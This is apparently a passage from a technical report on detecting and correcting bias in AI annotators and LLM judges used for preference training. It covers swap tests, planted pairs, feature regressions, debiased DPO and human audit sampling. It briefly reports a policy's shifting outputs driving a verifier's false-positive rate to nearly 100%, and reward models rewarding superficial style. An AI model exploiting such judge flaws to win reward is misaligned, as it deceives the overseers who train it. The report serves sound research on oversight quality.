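On a separate set of pairs with human judgments, the best single model was right 80.5% of the time, the majority vote 79.0% and the unanimous labels 83.1%. If the three models had erred independently, the unanimous labels would have been right about 97.6% of the time. Similarly, in the shared-draw example, keeping only unanimous pairs reduces the error rate from 10.4% to 1.5% when errors are independent, but only from 16.2% to 15.2% when their correlation is 0.6.

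A developer can also send the items with split votes to people instead of discarding them. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models split on 681 of the 1,000 items. Checking those would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. It would have missed the 29 items on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer, which random noise probably doesn't explain.

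## Which tests find bias without human labels?

When every annotator on a panel makes the same mistake, comparing their votes won't reveal it. Developers can still find many such mistakes without human labels. They can change something that should not affect a verdict and see whether the verdict changes, build pairs where they already know which response is better, or look for patterns in the scores.

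### The swap test

The annotator judges every pair in both orders, as in the order-bias studies described earlier. Suppose this gives the following results for 1,000 pairs.

| Annotator's two choices | Pairs | Judgments won by the response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Same response in both orders | 700 | 700 of 1,400 |
| Whichever response came first | 220 | 440 of 440 |
| Whichever response came second | 80 | 0 of 160 |
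| Total | 1,000 | 1,140 of 2,000 |

The annotator's verdict changes with the order of the responses on 30% of pairs, and the response shown first wins 57% of judgments. Developers need both figures because, if the 300 inconsistent pairs had split evenly between favoring the first response and favoring the second, the response shown first would have won exactly 50% of judgments and the annotator would have looked unbiased despite changing its verdict on those pairs.

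Some of these changes may be random noise, but noise should favour both places equally. Chance alone would give about 150 pairs each way, with a standard deviation of about 9, so 220 is strong evidence of a preference for the first place. The developer can measure the noise by repeating the judgments without swapping anything. If only 5% of verdicts change on repetition, noise explains little of the 30%.

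Repetition alone is a poor test for bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would agree with itself perfectly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that human experts have compared. They measured position bias as how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Yet these last two judges scored above 0.95 for test-retest reliability, which measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same items again.

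The result of a swap test also depends on which answers are paired. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs per question in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, much as a policy in training writes all the responses that an annotator compares. Judges were roughly 200% more inconsistent on the hard version, where even Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 had no stable preference in nearly a quarter of cases. A developer who runs the swap test on answers from different models may therefore greatly underestimate how inconsistent the judge will be in training.

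Feng and colleagues also tested whether a judge's verdicts on different pairs contradict each other. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits its verdicts. Their score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make a ranking possible.

Across thirteen models, both kinds of inconsistency correlated strongly (between 0.79 and 0.89) with results on benchmarks that have an answer key. These tests can therefore help a developer rule out weak annotators before paying for human labels. But a judge that always picked the longer answer would score perfectly on both tests, because its preference doesn't depend on the order of the answers and never leads to a contradiction.

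For the same reason, discarding pairs whose verdict changed doesn't remove other biases, and may concentrate them. If two answers are equally good, an annotator that favors longer answers is more likely to give a consistent verdict when one is much longer. The filter then keeps that pair and drops others whose answers are similar in length.

### One rule or the whole rulebook

Annotators that apply written principles, as in Constitutional AI, can also be tested for consistency by having them check a response against one rule, then against a full set of rules that includes it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that calls melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule on regulated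 advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour.

Judges were almost always more lenient when given the larger set of rules, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. A developer who adds principles to a constitution may therefore weaken the existing ones. Asking for structured reasoning did not reliably help, but training the judge further and making the rules clearer did. The test can't show which of the two verdicts is right, because a judge could also be too strict when applying only one rule.

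### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes for the trade publication IT Brief. It has three parts:

- Internal stability: the judge scores the same output several times. Large differences suggest that the scoring criteria are too ambiguous.
- Validation against human experts, with measures that correct for agreement by chance.
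- Several judges: separate evaluators each score one criterion, such as accuracy or tone, and at least two different models assess the same output.

Scoring each criterion separately is meant to limit the halo effect, in which good formatting or polished prose raises a response's score for accuracy. Stability checks and multiple judges need no human labels, but they would miss a bias that is stable and common to all the models. The comparison with human experts is therefore the most important check to keep.

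### The controlled rewrite

To test for a preference that doesn't depend on order, the developer changes one feature of a response and keeps its substance the same. For example, a language model might turn a paragraph into a list without adding or removing information. The annotator then judges the pair again, and the developer counts how often the preference reverses. The reversal rates reported earlier for lists and professional tone came from this kind of test.

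A count of reversals needs a control, because any rewording can reverse a close verdict. Suppose that turning the losing response into a list reverses 180 of 1,000 verdicts, while rewording it without a list reverses 70. The list then accounts for about 110 reversals, or 11% of pairs. The developer should also turn the winning response into a list. If the annotator favors lists, this should cause fewer reversals than an ordinary rewording, perhaps 30 instead of 70. If it causes more reversals, the rewriting model may be making responses worse.

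The test's main weakness is that rewrites can alter the substance. A model that converts a paragraph into a list may drop a qualification or correct a mistake, in which case the annotator may be right to change its verdict. Comparing two rewrites, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does, doesn't help if only one loses information.

Tests on rewritten pairs of answers can give very different results from tests on ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, for all 21 judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral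 (−0.04).

Both measurements could be right. In ordinary pairs, length varies together with accuracy, style and other qualities, and a single correlation can hide opposite preferences on different kinds of prompt. Expanded pairs isolate length better, but an expansion may add useful detail, so part of the preference for the longer answer may be justified. In the same study, preferences for style, mostly for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the five judges, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. Running only the swap test on these judges would have missed the much larger style preferences.

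### Planted pairs

In a planted pair, the developer knows in advance which response is better, for example because only one of two solutions to a sum is correct. The developer adds a feature suspected of causing bias, such as confident wording or formatting, to the wrong response and checks whether the annotator now chooses that response more often. The developer doesn't have to settle whether people might like the feature, because it can't make the wrong answer correct.

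*BiasScope* used this test on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively correct answers. A larger model rewrote the wrong responses to include a suspected feature while trying to keep their original conclusions. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the wrong response in 41.7% of the original pairs and in 52.5% of the rewritten ones, averaged over the features that had raised its error rate. The same share rose from 37.7% to 47.8% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

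The design of the pairs determines which biases they can reveal. Soumik cut some answers short, found that judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, and concluded that length alone can't explain their preferences on expanded pairs. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4, because a judge that just preferred short answers would have chosen the truncated ones. It is less convincing for Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also have chosen the complete version every time. Detecting that bias requires pairs in which the longer answer is the wrong one.

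Tests of verifiers should also include planted errors. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested whether 14 models could tell valid feedback from invalid or made-up feedback. The models accepted over 96% of the valid items but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. If 90% of a test set were valid, a judge with exactly those rates would be right 89% of the time, but its J would be only 0.21 (0.96 − 0.75). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%), for a J of 0.37.

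The judges mostly erred by accepting items they should have rejected, so AICET could partly compensate by rejecting any item that at least four of the 14 judges rejected. This cut the worst-case error from 14.8% with a majority vote to 2.8%.

Planted pairs may, however, differ from the responses in training. It is easy to plant errors in solutions to sums, but many training prompts ask for advice or creative writing, which have no answer key. An annotator's performance on one kind of pair is a poor guide to its performance on another. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by how well they agreed with each benchmark's labels, after correcting for chance, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. An annotator that isn't biased towards confident language in mathematics could still favour it in medical advice.

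### Comparing scores with and without a feature

Developers can also look for bias in scores they already have. Among responses to the same prompt, they compare the average score of those with a feature to the average score of those without it. OpenAI used this method in its search for outputs containing creature words. The comparison needs no new text, so it can cover millions of real training examples. However, if responses with the feature also tend to be better, their higher scores may reflect a preference for quality rather than for the feature.

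Suppose a judge gives correct responses 2 points and wrong ones 0, and adds 0.3 points for a list. If 75% of responses with lists are correct and 50% of those without lists are, the two groups average 1.8 and 1.0 points. The difference is 0.8 points, of which 0.5 comes from correctness. Comparing responses with and without lists separately among correct responses and among wrong ones gives the true bonus of 0.3.

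A regression makes many such comparisons at once:

score = a constant for the prompt + β₁ · (has feature 1) + β₂ · (has feature 2) + … + error

Each β (unrelated to the KL weight) is the estimated change in score when a response has the feature and all the other listed features stay the same. The constant removes differences between prompts. In the example, the coefficient for lists would be 0.3 if the regression included correctness and 0.8 if it didn't.

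### SEAL: what a reward model learned from its data

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call this coefficient the feature imprint. They studied an open reward model from OpenAssistant and the 160,800 pairs of dialogues it was trained on, which Anthropic had collected with human preference labels. They could compare the model with an earlier version that had not yet been trained on these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features. Training was meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, but might also teach the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, by accident.

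Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 points, so the model went from penalising harmless text to strongly rewarding it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.81-point lead still gives an eloquent response a 69% chance of beating one that is otherwise the same. However, eloquent responses may be better in ways that the 19 features don't cover, so this imprint alone doesn't prove a bias.

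The method's other two measures depend on the human labels. Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people rejected. It was 26% after training, made up of 18% of pairs in which the earlier version had made the same error and 8% in which training introduced it.

The 26% is not the reward model's error rate. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Some of the human labels may therefore be mistaken, or the two models may share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of all pairs, and Revel and colleagues' manual checks confirmed that many pairs were hard to tell apart.

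Alignment robustness measures whether small changes in wording turn correct rankings into wrong ones. Revel and colleagues had a small model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the response pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with human rankings fell from 74% to 71% of pairs. The researchers tested which changes in features explained the new errors, and only sentiment had a statistically significant effect, though a small one. The odds of an error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

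All three measures rely on a language model to mark the features, and Revel and colleagues found that some marks changed when a different model was used. If the model marks eloquence as helpfulness, the regression will attribute the effect of eloquence to helpfulness.

The same approach can test whether a judge follows its assigned criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, a 2025 paper on the design of judge benchmarks, measures how well a judge's scores on each criterion explain its overall verdicts. It finds that many widely used judges do not apply their criteria faithfully. The unexplained part of a verdict could be random noise or a preference that nobody has listed.

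### Searching for features nobody listed

A regression on 19 features can't identify any others, so several recent methods generate their own feature lists. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that earlier approaches with language models usually score features from a fixed set, and proposes finding the features in the data instead.

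*BiasScope* starts with seven known biases and adds them to wrong responses. When the judge picks a wrong response, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads these explanations and identifies biases in them. Each new candidate goes through the planted-pair test, and those that pass join the list for the next round. In at most four rounds, this found between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct). One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

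These counts are probably too high. *BiasScope* accepts a candidate if the judge's error rate rises at all. A rewrite with no real effect will still change some verdicts by chance, and in nearly half of such cases the error rate will rise. Keeping only the candidates that raised the error rate also exaggerates their average effect. A developer can avoid both problems by testing the surviving candidates on new pairs and requiring a difference too large to attribute to chance.

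*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for reasons for a reward model's scores and filters them with counterfactual tests, which check whether the score changes when the supposed reason does. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training against these features made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues and largely preserved their general ability. But 50 pairs are enough to find only common features. A feature that occurs in 1% of pairs has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample that small.

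Developers can search the labels for bias without using a judge. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for simple features that predict which response in a dataset is labeled better. It searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, with no features specified in advance. In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting dominated the features that predicted rejection. A judge that merely penalized long, formatted answers could therefore look accurate on that subset, so developers should search their own test sets the same way.

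In the safety subset, the strongest feature was an apologetic refusal, which multiplied the odds of one label by 161. This isn't necessarily a bias, because refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. In a third subset, which covered following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. *UNMASK* doesn't establish whether that subset has no superficial patterns or has some that its simple features can't describe.

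Methods that use a language model to propose features can also miss biases that the model shares with the judge. For example, if both favor a confident tone, the model may read the judge's explanations without flagging that preference as a bias.

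## What can a small set of human labels measure and correct?

People can catch a bias that every available model shares, but having them label the whole training set would remove the reason for using AI feedback. A developer can instead have people label a small random sample, measure how much the AI annotator's labels differ from theirs, and correct for the difference.

### Subtracting the measured bias

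Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer policy A's response to policy B's. The AI annotator compares the two on 10,000 prompts and prefers A 62% of the time. On another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both the annotator and people choose. The annotator prefers A on 305 of them (61%) and people prefer A on 270 (54%). The annotator therefore overrates A by 7 points, and the corrected win rate is

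62% − (61% − 54%) = 55%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for averages, quantiles and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. The method's confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions, and they get narrower as the predictions get better. The Bradley–Terry formula is a form of logistic regression, so a developer could also use the method to estimate how many points people award for length.

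The same sum can be written as 54% + (62% − 61%) = 55%. It starts from the human result and uses the AI labels only to adjust for the 500 prompts being slightly less favourable to A than the 10,000. Any constant bias in the AI labels cancels in the subtraction.

To find the margin of error, count a win for A as 1 and a loss as 0. The 95% margin is

1.96 · √( variance of the AI labels / 10,000 + variance of (AI label − human label) / 500 )

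In this example, the annotator chose A and people chose B on 68 of the 500 pairs, and the reverse happened on 33. They disagreed on about 20% of pairs, and the margin of error is 4.0 points.

| Method | Estimated win rate of A | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels alone | 62.0% | 1.0 |
| AI and human labels pooled | 61.6% | 0.9 |
| 500 human labels alone | 54.0% | 4.4 |
| Subtracting the measured bias | 55.0% | 4.0 |
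| Correcting with the two error rates | 55.7% | 6.1 |

The first two rows have the smallest margins of error but the worst estimates, because the margin covers only sampling error, not bias. Pooling the labels hardly helps, since 500 human labels have little effect on an average that includes 10,000 AI labels.

The last row uses an older approach. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that using an AI judge is a classical measurement-error problem, like using a medical test that is sometimes wrong. The annotator chose A on 88% of the pairs where people chose A and on 30% of the pairs where people chose B, so its J is 0.58. The backward correction for noisy verifiers (here, subtract 30% and divide by J) gives 55.7%. It magnifies the sampling error, so the margin is wider than with the human labels alone. Its advantage is that it works even if A's share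 of wins differs between the human-labelled pairs and the large set, as long as the two error rates are the same in both.

### How much do the AI labels add?

In this example, the AI labels add very little. About 600 human labels alone would give the same 4.0-point margin, so the 10,000 AI labels add roughly as much precision as 100 more human labels. If the AI annotator disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs and had a bias of one point, the margin would fall to about 2.2 points, and 500 human labels combined with the AI labels would be as precise as 2,000 human labels alone. AI labels therefore help most when the annotator agrees closely with people.

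A poor AI annotator can make the estimate worse. When the two policies are close, the variance of a human label is about 0.25, and the variance of the difference between the AI and human labels is roughly the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree more than about 25% of the time, the simple correction gives a wider margin of error than the human labels alone.

Xia and colleagues note that a later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving more weight to the human labels. It multiplies the AI adjustment, here 62% − 61%, by a factor that depends on how closely the AI and human labels are related. The best factor in the example is 0.58, which gives an estimate of 54.6% and a margin of 3.6 points. For a useless AI annotator, the factor is close to zero, so the result is close to that from the human labels alone.

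These methods correct an average, which is enough to compare two policies. They do not identify which individual AI labels are wrong, so a policy trained on those labels can still learn from the errors.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to training. Their debiased DPO (DDPO) starts from the ordinary DPO loss for one pair, written here as ℓ, which is large when the policy's preference contradicts the label. The new loss is

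average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the human-labelled pairs

With w = 1, the two AI terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels would have given. When the AI annotator and the person agree on a human-labelled pair, that pair adds nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the bracketed term is −m, where m is the policy's reward for the annotator's choice minus its reward for the other response. Subtracting this term adds m to the loss, so training reduces the difference.

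This push doesn't weaken as the lead falls, whereas the ordinary DPO loss flattens once the policy fits a label. A large model that can memorise individual pairs might therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing the lead to extreme values on a few human-labelled pairs. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards and a policy class of limited complexity, but a developer would have to watch for it.

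The weight w corrects for human labels that come from different responses than the AI labels do, for example from an older public dataset. It is a density ratio:

w = [p_AI(y₁) / p_human(y₁)] · [p_AI(y₂) / p_human(y₂)]

Here p_AI(y) is the probability of response y under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses, and p_human(y) is its probability under the source of the human-labelled ones. Suppose lists appear in 60% of the AI-labelled responses and 20% of the human-labelled ones, and the two groups are otherwise alike. A human-labelled pair with two lists then gets a weight of 9, a pair with one list 1.5, and a pair with none 0.25. The reweighted sample has the same share of lists as the AI-labelled responses, but its 500 labels are only as informative as 125 unweighted ones because a few pairs carry much of the weight.

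Real responses differ in many features. If one model gives each of 200 tokens a 2% higher probability than the other does, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response is about 52. A developer can avoid such extreme weights by drawing the human sample from the same responses that the AI annotator labels, which makes every weight 1.

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much human reward the trained policy loses compared with the best possible one. Apart from constants, the loss is at most

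(1 / βε) · [ √(v/N) + √(v·ν/n) + √ν · (error in w) ]

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, ν is the rate at which the two kinds of label disagree, and v measures the complexity of the policy class. Collecting more AI labels shrinks only the first term. Halving the second term requires four times as many human labels or an AI annotator that disagrees with people a quarter as often. The third term is zero when the weights are known exactly.

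These trends are more useful than the bound's value. The quantity ε is a lower limit on the probability that the reference policy assigns to any single response. For responses of several hundred tokens, that probability is so small that the bound becomes extremely large.

A second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of its starting version, subtracts the measured bias as in the win-rate example, and trains the policy to raise the corrected estimate. The policy has to generate new responses throughout training, and the weights change as the policy does. DIPO's bound multiplies the error in the weights by the annotator's error, so the product is small if either error is small.

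### How well does the corrected training work?

In their main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in preference datasets, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs to serve as the human sample. They compared ordinary DPO trained on this mixture, DDPO trained on the same data with the correction, and an "oracle" trained on entirely correct labels. In the sentiment task, a small model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the table gives win rates against the starting model. The other rows give win rates against reference responses in the datasets.

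| Task | Source of the wrong labels | Mixed labels | DDPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarisation | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | A weak model's errors | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed most of the gap in every row. But the first three rows don't test systematic error, because the labels the paper calls biased were flipped at random. Some of DDPO's advantage may also come from a stronger training signal, since a lower β can offset some of the effect of random flips and every test used default settings.

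The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the human sample alone. The annotator's 40% disagreement rate is well above the level at which the simple correction starts to estimate win rates less precisely than human labels alone. A policy trained only on the correct labels, which cover a fifth of the data, might have done as well.

The last row is the most relevant to AI feedback. Qwen3-1.7B labelled the pairs, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, and the smaller model's errors presumably included real biases. DDPO closed about 60% of the gap, less than in the other three tests. However, the larger model also judged the final results, so any preference that the two models share would have counted as correct. The "human" labels in the sentiment task also came from a model, GPT-4o-mini.

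DIPO did less well on the sentiment task, despite its stronger theoretical guarantee. It reached 87.4%, compared with 79.9% for its uncorrected counterpart and 96.4% for that method's oracle. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's result to 89.6%.

### Using human labels to guide the AI annotator

Human labels can also improve AI labels before training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People first checked a small set of pairs. For each new pair, the pipeline searched this set for similar cases and added up to eight of them, with their human labels, to the AI annotators' prompt. It also looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes, to focus labelling on the model's weaknesses.

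The team relabelled the human-checked pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures favour the methods that use AI, because the original labels were not independent of it. Annotators could consult search engines and leading language models, and for objective pairs a language model often checked the responses beforehand. The rules forbade annotators from relying completely on AI, but a mistake they shared with it would still count as agreement. The retrieved examples apparently came from the same human-checked set, which could further raise the figures in the last row. The gap between AI and unaided people on subjective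 pairs is harder to explain this way. At 37% disagreement, AI labels would do little to narrow a confidence interval.

Training reward models on the different labels gives another way to compare them. Filtering new pairs with AI alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. A separate comparison varied how people worked. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on what a good answer needed, the score rose to 72.1, and with the full procedure, including search engines and AI tools, it rose to 74.2. The team used a different batch of pairs for each condition, and the batches alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be chance. Quick human judgments are therefore a poor standard for measuring an AI annotator.

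The finished reward models are also better than their predecessors at rejecting polished but wrong answers. On RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has the better style, the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters picked the better response 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* found Skywork-Reward-V2 highly susceptible to several biases, so careful human curation reduced the problem without removing it.

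### What happens when reviewers see the AI label first?

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the practice of showing people an AI annotator's label and asking them to correct it, in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes it contained. A theme counted if at least three people chose it. One group worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

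The unaided group confirmed 40% of GPT-4's themes. Groups that saw the suggestions confirmed 81% to 87%, whether or not the screen said that the suggestions came from AI. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. People who saw the suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, but they didn't work faster.

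Some of the change may have been an improvement, since a suggestion can remind a reader of a theme they overlooked. The unaided group found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while a group with suggestions found it in 19. The experiment had no expert answers that could show which count is more accurate. Preference labels offer only two choices rather than 20, so suggestions could have a smaller effect on them.

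Even a moderate effect would make an audit misleading. Suppose reviewers in the win-rate example saw the annotator's choice and adopted it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The measured bias would fall from 7 points to 3.5, and the corrected win rate would be 58.5% instead of 55%. The margin of error would also shrink, from 4.0 points to 2.9, because the two sets of labels would agree more often. The interval would then run from 55.6% to 61.4%, which excludes the correct estimate of 55%. Raters who secretly consult a chatbot, as some OpenAI contractors did, could have a similar effect.

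To test which mistakes reviewers catch, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's but had written them themselves and planted errors. Reviewers caught 82% of typos such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught 31% of the errors that only someone who understood the rules for counting emissions could spot.

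Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made unaided. Some of the tables were also hard, and on one of them only 21% of reviewers recognised that the suggested figure was right. The experiment does show that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they let fewer errors pass. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Reviewers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value after each rejection, so an audit form should take the same effort whichever response the reviewer picks.

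### Errors that human raters share

Human raters can still be wrong when they can't see the AI label. If they choose the wrong response at random in 10% of pairs, a true win rate of 55% is measured as 54%, and 70% as 66%. If the raters share a bias, the correction moves the AI labels towards that bias, and collecting more human labels makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters who work under prolonged stress, or who read distressing material for hours, might come to share a preference for responses that offer immediate sympathy and validation. The evidence for this hypothesis comes mostly from content moderation, and nobody has shown the effect in preference labels. If the effect exists, raters' preferences should shift with time on the job and with recent exposure to distressing prompts. A company with rater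 records could check this.

In the paper's illustrative example, if raters produce 20% of the labels in a stressed state that raises their preference for a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 percentage points. That gives the preferred kind of response a reward lead of about 0.12 over an otherwise equal one, which training can then amplify.

Like AI annotators with correlated errors, human raters who share an employer, instructions and working conditions provide less information than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they count as only 48 independent raters by the formula for the effective number of annotators. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so these figures are only an illustration.

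The same formula applies when one person labels several pairs. If ten people each label 50 of the 500 audit pairs and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 500 labels are equivalent to 145 independent ones, and the margin for the human labels alone grows from 4.4 points to 8.1. If a hundred people labelled five pairs each, the margin would be 4.8 points.

### When people really disagree

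A developer also needs to know how often people really disagree with each other to tell whether the 20% disagreement in the win-rate example is good or bad. If people split 80–20 on every pair, 20% is the lowest rate any annotator could achieve, and two people would disagree on 32% of pairs.

An annotator that always picks the majority's choice also exaggerates small leads. If people choose policy A 54% of the time overall, the annotator chooses A 56.7% of the time, even though it identifies every majority correctly. Subtracting the measured difference removes the exaggeration from the win rate, but it doesn't restore the minority's preferences to the training data. The developer has to collect several human labels per pair or have the annotator give probabilities to do that.

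A small set of labels estimates an average more precisely when each label goes to a different pair. If people split 80–20 on each pair and the policies are evenly matched, 500 pairs with one label each give a margin of error of 4.4 points, while 100 pairs with five labels each give 6.8. A reasonable compromise is to collect one label on most pairs and a second, from another person, on perhaps a hundred to measure how often people disagree.

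### Drawing the audit sample

A correction is only as good as the sample behind it. These rules follow from the experiments and calculations above:

- Draw pairs at random from the responses that the AI annotator is labelling now. A sample of doubtful cases overstates the error rate, and a sample of easy ones understates it.
- Hide the AI label, the names of the models and any earlier human label, and shuffle the order of the two responses.
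- Let raters look up facts and run code, but not ask a language model which response is better.
- Spread the work over many people and record who labelled what and when.
- Let raters declare a tie and count it as half a win for each side. Dropping the pairs they find difficult would remove the cases where the annotator's habits may matter most.

If reviewers' comments on the AI label would be useful, reviewers can see the label after submitting their own choice. Only the choice they made before seeing it should be used in the correction.

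A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose that in 10% of pairs only policy A's response contains a list, and that the annotator overrates A by 16 points on these pairs and by 6 on the rest, or 7 overall. A random sample of 500 pairs would include about 50 list pairs, so the developer would measure the 16-point bias with a margin of error of 11.6 points. A stratified sample fixes the number of pairs from each group in advance. With 200 list pairs and 300 others, the margin for the list pairs falls to 5.8 points, but the margin for the corrected overall win rate rises from 4.0 to 4.6.

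The developer then has to weight each group's bias by the group's real share, which gives a bias of 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 6 = 7 points. A plain average over the 500 labels would give a bias of 10 points and a corrected win rate of 52% instead of 55%. It is useful to group pairs by whether the responses differ greatly in length, by type of task, and by whether the question is subjective or objective. Pairs on which several AI annotators agree should have their own group, because a bias the annotators share would otherwise go unchecked.

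The sample size depends on the precision the developer needs. Measuring a bias to within 2 points takes about 1,900 human labels if human and AI labels disagree 20% of the time, and about 480 if they disagree 5% of the time. The developer should also keep some of the human labels out of training. A policy or reward model trained on the human sample, as in DDPO, has adapted to those pairs, so testing it on them would make the correction look more successful than it is.

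## How can drift be detected while training continues?

An audit by human raters measures an annotator's errors at one point in time, and those errors can change as training continues. Drift is a change over time in how well the labels match the standard they are meant to reflect. It can come from a change in the annotator, the responses or the standard.

The annotator changes when a provider updates the model behind an API or when the developer edits the prompt. Even a small edit can change how closely the annotator agrees with experts. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 paraphrases of one prompt that asked GPT-4 to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Agreement with expert assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 in Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

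The policy's responses change as it learns. In Egashira's arithmetic experiments, this change alone drove one verifier's false positive rate to nearly 100%. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human standard "judge drift" when it happens as the incoming cases change.

The standard for a correct label changes when the developer changes what it wants the labels to capture. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. When weekly reviews find a recurring problem that the guidelines don't cover, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, which can make previously correct labels wrong.

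### Which check detects which change?

| Check | Annotator changes | Responses change | Standard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator relabels a fixed audit set, and the developer compares its labels with stored human labels | Yes | No | No |
| People relabel part of the fixed audit set | No | No | Yes |
| People label a fresh audit sample of the policy's current responses, and the developer compares their labels with the annotator's | Yes | Yes | Yes |

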